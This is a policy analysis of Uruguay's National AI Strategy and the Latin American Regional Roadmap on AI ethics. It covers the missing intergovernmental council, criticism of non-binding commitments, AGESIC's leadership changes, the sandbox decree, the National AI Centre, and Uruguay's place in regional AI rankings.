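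The study of public security goes further than Uruguay's own strategy on the subject. It was meant to examine bias in policing and other security uses of AI, including how ethnicity, gender and economic status combine to put some people at greater risk. A regional study could give a government evidence for restricting a system, but it could not require any police force to give researchers access to its systems.

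### Risks, sovereignty and the missing council

The Montevideo Declaration refers to risks in general terms, especially risks to human rights. The Regional Roadmap is more specific and raises concerns including election disinformation, lost jobs, discrimination, threats to privacy and intellectual property, and AI's water use, electricity use and greenhouse gas emissions. It does not mention autonomous weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks or loss of human control over advanced systems. This emphasis is understandable for governments that mostly deal with systems developed elsewhere, but cyberattacks were already a serious problem for Uruguay.

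The Montevideo Declaration uses sovereignty in two senses. The governments described the Regional Roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty", a term they did not define but which suggests joint action to depend less on foreign technology. They also emphasised each country's power to set its own policy according to its interests, priorities and laws, which leaves every government free not to join in. The two are compatible if countries choose to pool computing or data, but the text does not commit them to do so.

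Regional sovereignty had been a goal, but Federico Lecumberry, who teaches machine learning at the Universidad de la República, noticed that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the 2026 Santo Domingo text. In SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), he said the concept implied using knowledge produced in and for the region.

The plan for an intergovernmental council was dropped even sooner. Neither the Montevideo Declaration nor the Regional Roadmap mentions it, although the Working Group was originally meant to prepare for one. The governments gave no reason. A council would have needed members, powers and probably a budget, while a permanent Working Group let the governments keep meeting without settling any of these. The change made agreement easier but left the region without a body that could one day adopt common standards on its members' behalf.

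### Criticism and replies

Victor Muñoz, a former chief information officer of Colombia's government, criticised this lack of institutions six weeks after the summit. Muñoz (2024) wrote in *Inteligencia artificial* that the region's AI initiatives were mostly declaratory and non-binding, and that the region had no specialised bodies to supervise compliance. He contrasted this with the European Union, whose AI Act includes binding duties and detailed supervision. He also doubted that many governments in the region had the technical staff and money to assess high-risk systems properly.

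Muñoz is right about the weakness, but the comparison with Europe is limited because a ministerial summit on AI ethics lacks the European Union's power to pass laws that bind its members. A binding text would have needed ratification in each country and would probably have attracted fewer governments. The voluntary one brought together countries with political systems as different as those of Cuba, Brazil and El Salvador. The planned method for designing regulation could also help countries write binding rules at home, with UNESCO and CAF assisting those that asked.

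Governments could have made the voluntary approach stricter without a treaty by promising to publish a national progress report each year or naming an institution responsible for each product. The Regional Roadmap provides for annual reports on how the region applies UNESCO's assessment tools. But the governments expressed only an interest in extending the RAM to every country, so those with the most to hide could decline to be assessed.

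Muñoz also found that the Regional Roadmap came almost entirely from the UNESCO Recommendation. It is fair to ask how regional the approach was, particularly as UNESCO helped organise the summit and offered to serve as secretariat. The principles are largely UNESCO's, but the choice of election disinformation, discrimination in public security and shared computing from a very broad list reflects problems that matter in Latin America and the Caribbean.

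The Santiago, Cartagena and eLAC processes also risked duplicating each other's work, because all three covered AI policy in the same year. The governments acknowledged this risk and asked the Working Group to coordinate with eLAC and the region's e-government network "where appropriate". They did not merge the groups or divide AI policy among them, so the same few officials in a small country could still have to prepare for several sets of meetings.

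Globethics (2026) took a more favourable view, counting the Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo declarations among the region's strengths, but it found uneven progress on the conditions needed to benefit from AI. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net in July 2026 that the most important measure was how many countries turned their commitments into public policy, not how many documents they produced. By that measure, delivering all 11 Montevideo products on time would count for little unless governments then used them.

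## Carrying out the strategy and the regional roadmap

AGESIC had two new directors in the thirteen months after Paguas left. Daniel Mordecki, who replaced him in March 2025, resigned that December after losing the Presidency's confidence. The Presidency appointed Cristina Zubillaga executive director in April 2026, in a resolution citing only the need to fill the post. The gap of about four months came at a bad time, because the National AI Strategy had left its deadlines, targets and lead institutions to be settled later.

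There was more continuity among the staff. Virginia Pardo, who had worked on both the strategy and the Montevideo summit, stayed through the change of government and both changes of director. She was still running the agency's information society work in June 2026, and she represented Uruguay at the next regional summit. The agency therefore kept at least one official who knew why the strategy and the Regional Roadmap took the form they did.

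### The strategy under a new government

President Yamandú Orsi's government seems to have kept the National AI Strategy, and there is no sign that the strategy was revised or withdrawn. The best evidence is the December 2025 decree on regulatory sandboxes. It created a technical committee whose tasks include advising on measures that favour innovation, as part of designing and developing the national AI and data strategies. But the decree does not name the 2024 strategy, and the law requires AGESIC to have such strategies whoever is in government.

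Orsi's statements are compatible with the strategy but do not depend on it. At an AI event in New York on 22 September 2026, he called for regulation that protects rights and suggested promoting Uruguay as a trustworthy regional hub for developing, testing and scaling up AI, according to la diaria's *Orsi participó en evento sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). The strategy also combines rights with innovation, as do most national AI strategies.

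It is unclear whether AGESIC finished the implementation plan. No published version has been found, nor has the public monitoring tool or any of the six-monthly reports that lead institutions were supposed to file there. Officials may have an internal plan, but it would not let the public check progress, as the monitoring tool was meant to. If reporting had begun when the Strategic Committee approved the strategy in November 2024, four reports would have been due by now.

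The missing plan also makes the strategy hard to evaluate. Its 70 actions cover most of what a government might do with AI, so almost any new project will match one of them. Crediting the strategy with a project would therefore require some evidence that officials acted because of it.

### Results in Uruguay

The table matches the main developments up to early December 2026 with the strategy's lines of action.

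| Line of action | Development | Link to the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory frameworks; public administration | Draft decree on AI in the state, not yet signed when last reported | Not established |
| Regulatory frameworks; data | Decree on sandboxes and data spaces, December 2025 | Based on Article 75 of Law 20,212 |
| Research and innovation | National AI Centre, opened September 2026 | Not established |
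| Public administration | AI laboratory with Microsoft: three projects finished, five under way | Not established |
| Public administration | Observatory of AI in the State | Discussed in the strategy's dialogue meetings, but planned since 2020 |
| Talent | Agreement to train officials in all 19 departments, authorised July 2026 | Not established |

The draft decree could matter most because it would turn some of the strategy's principles into duties. Telenoche reported on 24 November 2026 that the draft provides for risk assessment, human supervision of AI systems, and channels for queries and complaints. AGESIC would run those channels, according to *Orsi firmará decreto para regular uso de la inteligencia artificial* (Magni, 2026). Public bodies would also have to disclose when they use AI (Caras y Caretas, *El Estado deberá decir cuándo usa inteligencia artificial*).

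The decree was probably further from completion than some headlines implied. Magni reported that Orsi would sign it, but a day later la diaria's *Agesic prepara reglas para el uso de inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (2026) described a proposal that AGESIC was still working on and planned to send to the executive branch. At its annual event that day, the agency presented its agenda and trials that let people use public services through messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

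A disclosure rule would make the other protections more useful, since people can't challenge an automated decision if they don't know a machine was involved. One weakness of the complaint channels is that AGESIC would sometimes receive complaints about itself, since it runs many of the state's digital systems and is starting to use AI in its own procedures. Collecting complaints is also a much smaller power than ordering a ministry to correct a decision or stop using a system.

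Even if Orsi signs the decree, it will apply only to public administration, as the 2020 strategy did. Applying the rules to the state first is reasonable, because the government can do it without parliament and learn from the results. But Article 74 provides for a strategy covering both the public and private sectors, and two years after its approval the private-sector part has produced little that is binding.

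The sandbox decree gives companies test environments and creates "data spaces", shared arrangements for reusing data held by the state and others. Any proposal that involves personal data needs a favourable opinion from the data protection unit. Presidencia de Uruguay also declared the sandboxes a promoted activity under the investment law, which makes tax benefits possible. It told AGESIC to agree on full or partial funding for projects, but the funding article does not set an amount.

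The committee had 120 days from the decree's approval, until 1 April 2026, to publish its criteria and the minimum requirements for participants. Most of that time fell between Mordecki's resignation and Zubillaga's appointment. AGESIC must list on its website every proposal the committee has assessed, with its purpose and any results. That list will be a good test of the policy, because the sandbox framework needs applicants to achieve anything.

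### The National AI Centre and the Microsoft laboratory

Uruguay opened its National AI Centre on 7 September 2026 with an initial $10 million loan from the Inter-American Development Bank, to be spent over four and a half years. Diego Garagorry is its executive director and Matías Di Martino its scientific director. The centre is meant to do research and turn it into tools that companies and the state can use, starting from problems the country needs to solve. Its fields include health, education and agriculture, and Garagorry gave early autism detection and satellite image analysis as examples, according to la diaria's *Uruguay lanza Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

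This addresses the lack of equipment and resources that researcher Aiala Rosá complained about while AGESIC was writing the strategy. The loan comes to about $2.2 million a year, enough to support a research group but very little for training large models. The centre will probably be most useful if it adapts existing models to Uruguayan data and problems. Computing capacity may come from ANTEL, which will invest $70 million in a data centre for AI, according to the Argentine news site Ámbito.

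The government's AI for Good Laboratory, set up with Microsoft, works on a smaller scale and more quickly. It took on eight projects in its first six months. Three were finished by 5 October 2026, and the other five were due to end that month. The target is 16 projects a year for three years, so at that point the laboratory was on schedule only if projects are counted when they start. In *Gobierno uruguayo desarrolla ocho proyectos de inteligencia artificial* (Barrios, 2026), Lucila Arboleya, president of the Technological Laboratory of Uruguay (LATU), said that reaching eight in six months was a result in itself.

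The projects include pest detection and document processing. UTE, the state electricity company, is automating work on tender documents, and AGESIC is using AI to process administrative procedures. These are sensible first uses because staff can compare the output with work they already know how to do. The number of projects is a poor measure of their value. Better measures would be how many projects the institutions still use a year later, how much time the systems save and how often they make mistakes.

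The laboratory costs $400,000 a year, or $25,000 for each project if it meets its target. According to Cardozo in *Uruguay apuesta a la inteligencia artificial para mejorar la eficiencia del Estado*, Microsoft matches every dollar the state invests with credits for Azure, its cloud computing service. The credits make projects cheap to start, but a public body that builds a system on Azure may find it expensive to move later. The strategy encouraged open models and proposed conditions for the state's AI purchases, and both would help reduce this risk.

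### The observatory and its survey

The Observatory of AI in the State is the most clearly connected to the strategy. Its aims include encouraging ethical and reliable use of AI and giving people access to information about how the state uses it. According to gub.uy's *Sixth National Open Government Action Plan 2025*, public bodies, companies, academics and civil society groups helped design it in workshops, and participants had discussed its potential in the dialogue meetings on the AI strategy. The 2020 strategy had already called for an observatory, so the idea did not come from those meetings, though they may have shaped it.

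A survey of state bodies found 27 cases of AI use, of which only eight were in operation. The other 19 were in development, implementation or testing, or had been discontinued, and nine bodies reported no cases, according to gub.uy. Ceibal, the public centre for technology in education, accounted for eight of the 27 cases but had only one in operation. The state insurance bank had three of the eight working systems.

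Judging by these numbers, public bodies seem to have been trying out AI much more than relying on it. The survey is a limited check on the state, though, because each body reported its own cases. The count therefore leaves out any system that officials did not recognise as AI or did not know their staff were using. The survey also groups abandoned projects with those still in development, which hides the failures that other institutions could learn from.

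AGESIC's recommendations on algorithmic transparency cover both access to information about a system and explanations that people can understand. This is close to the 2024 strategy's principle of transparency and explainability, but according to gub.uy, the recommendations are based on the principles and pillars of the 2020 strategy. Some of what looks like delivery of the new strategy therefore continues older work, so the source of each policy needs checking.

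In July 2026 Presidencia de la República also authorised an agreement between UNESCO's regional office and the Office of Planning and Budget to train officials from all 19 departments in the responsible use of AI, which would extend training beyond central government. Departmental governments deal with people directly and often have fewer specialists than ministries, so the training could fill a gap. The authorisation is only a first step. The Office of Planning and Budget, not AGESIC, signs the agreement for Uruguay.

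None of these projects deals directly with employment, which has its own line of action. They also do little to reduce the gaps in who uses AI. Ámbito has reported that half of Uruguayans have never used it and that use differs widely by level of education. A strategy that promises benefits for the whole population should eventually change those figures, and that change would be better evidence of success than the number of projects.

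### The Regional Roadmap and the delayed summit

Uruguay chaired the regional Working Group for almost 21 months, from October 2024 until the Santo Domingo summit of 25 and 26 June 2026. Chile had led it for about one year. The governments had promised in Montevideo to meet annually, so the Santo Domingo summit, the third, was more than eight months late.

The reason for the delay is unclear. The change of government in Uruguay and the turnover at AGESIC may have slowed the group's work, but there is no direct evidence of this. The annual summit was also easy to delay, because it depended on a country volunteering to host it and nobody faced any consequence for missing the date.

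It is also unclear how many of the Regional Roadmap's 11 products the governments finished. Most were due in October 2025, but no public account of finished products has come to light. Some of the studies and guides may exist without being widely known. But the computing study and the method for designing regulation were meant to help governments make decisions, and they can't do that if officials in the region don't know about them.

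The resolution that sent Pardo to Santo Domingo describes Uruguay as an active member of the Working Group but does not list anything the group produced. According to Presidencia de Uruguay, the summit was to adopt the Santo Domingo Declaration, approve a roadmap for 2026–2027 and transfer the chair to the Dominican Republic. The Dominican government's technology office organised the meeting with CAF and UNESCO and paid for Pardo's flight and accommodation. Uruguay paid $279.45 in daily allowances and $14 for travel insurance. Such support helps small states attend, but it also shows how much the process still relies on hosts and international organisations.

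The new roadmap keeps the five areas of the first. The problems in those areas remain, and governments can use the new roadmap to complete unfinished work. But without an account of the first roadmap's results, outsiders can't tell whether the second builds on finished studies or repeats the same promises. There was also a gap between the two, because the first roadmap's general deadline passed in October 2025 and the second was not up for approval until June 2026.

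Lecumberry noticed that the Santo Domingo Declaration does not use the word "sovereignty." The omission may have little practical effect, because infrastructure remains one of the five areas.

### What the rankings can show

Uruguay ranked third, behind Chile and Brazil, in the 2024 edition of the Latin American AI Index, which appeared shortly before the strategy's approval. It ranked third again in 2025. The index, produced by ECLAC and Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, compares 19 countries on enabling conditions such as infrastructure and talent, on research and adoption, and on governance.

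An unchanged rank does not prove that the strategy had no effect. A country can improve and keep the same rank if its neighbours improve too, and internet access and scientific training change slowly. The index also scores countries partly on whether they have a national strategy, so a government can raise its score by adopting one before carrying out any of it.

The Global Index on Responsible AI looks more closely at human rights, governance and the capacity to use AI responsibly, and counts the work of civil society and other non-state groups as well as that of governments. Its first edition, published in June 2024, covered 138 countries and used evidence from November 2021 to November 2023. Uruguay's score can serve as a baseline, but it can't reflect the strategy, which the Strategic Committee approved a year after that period ended.
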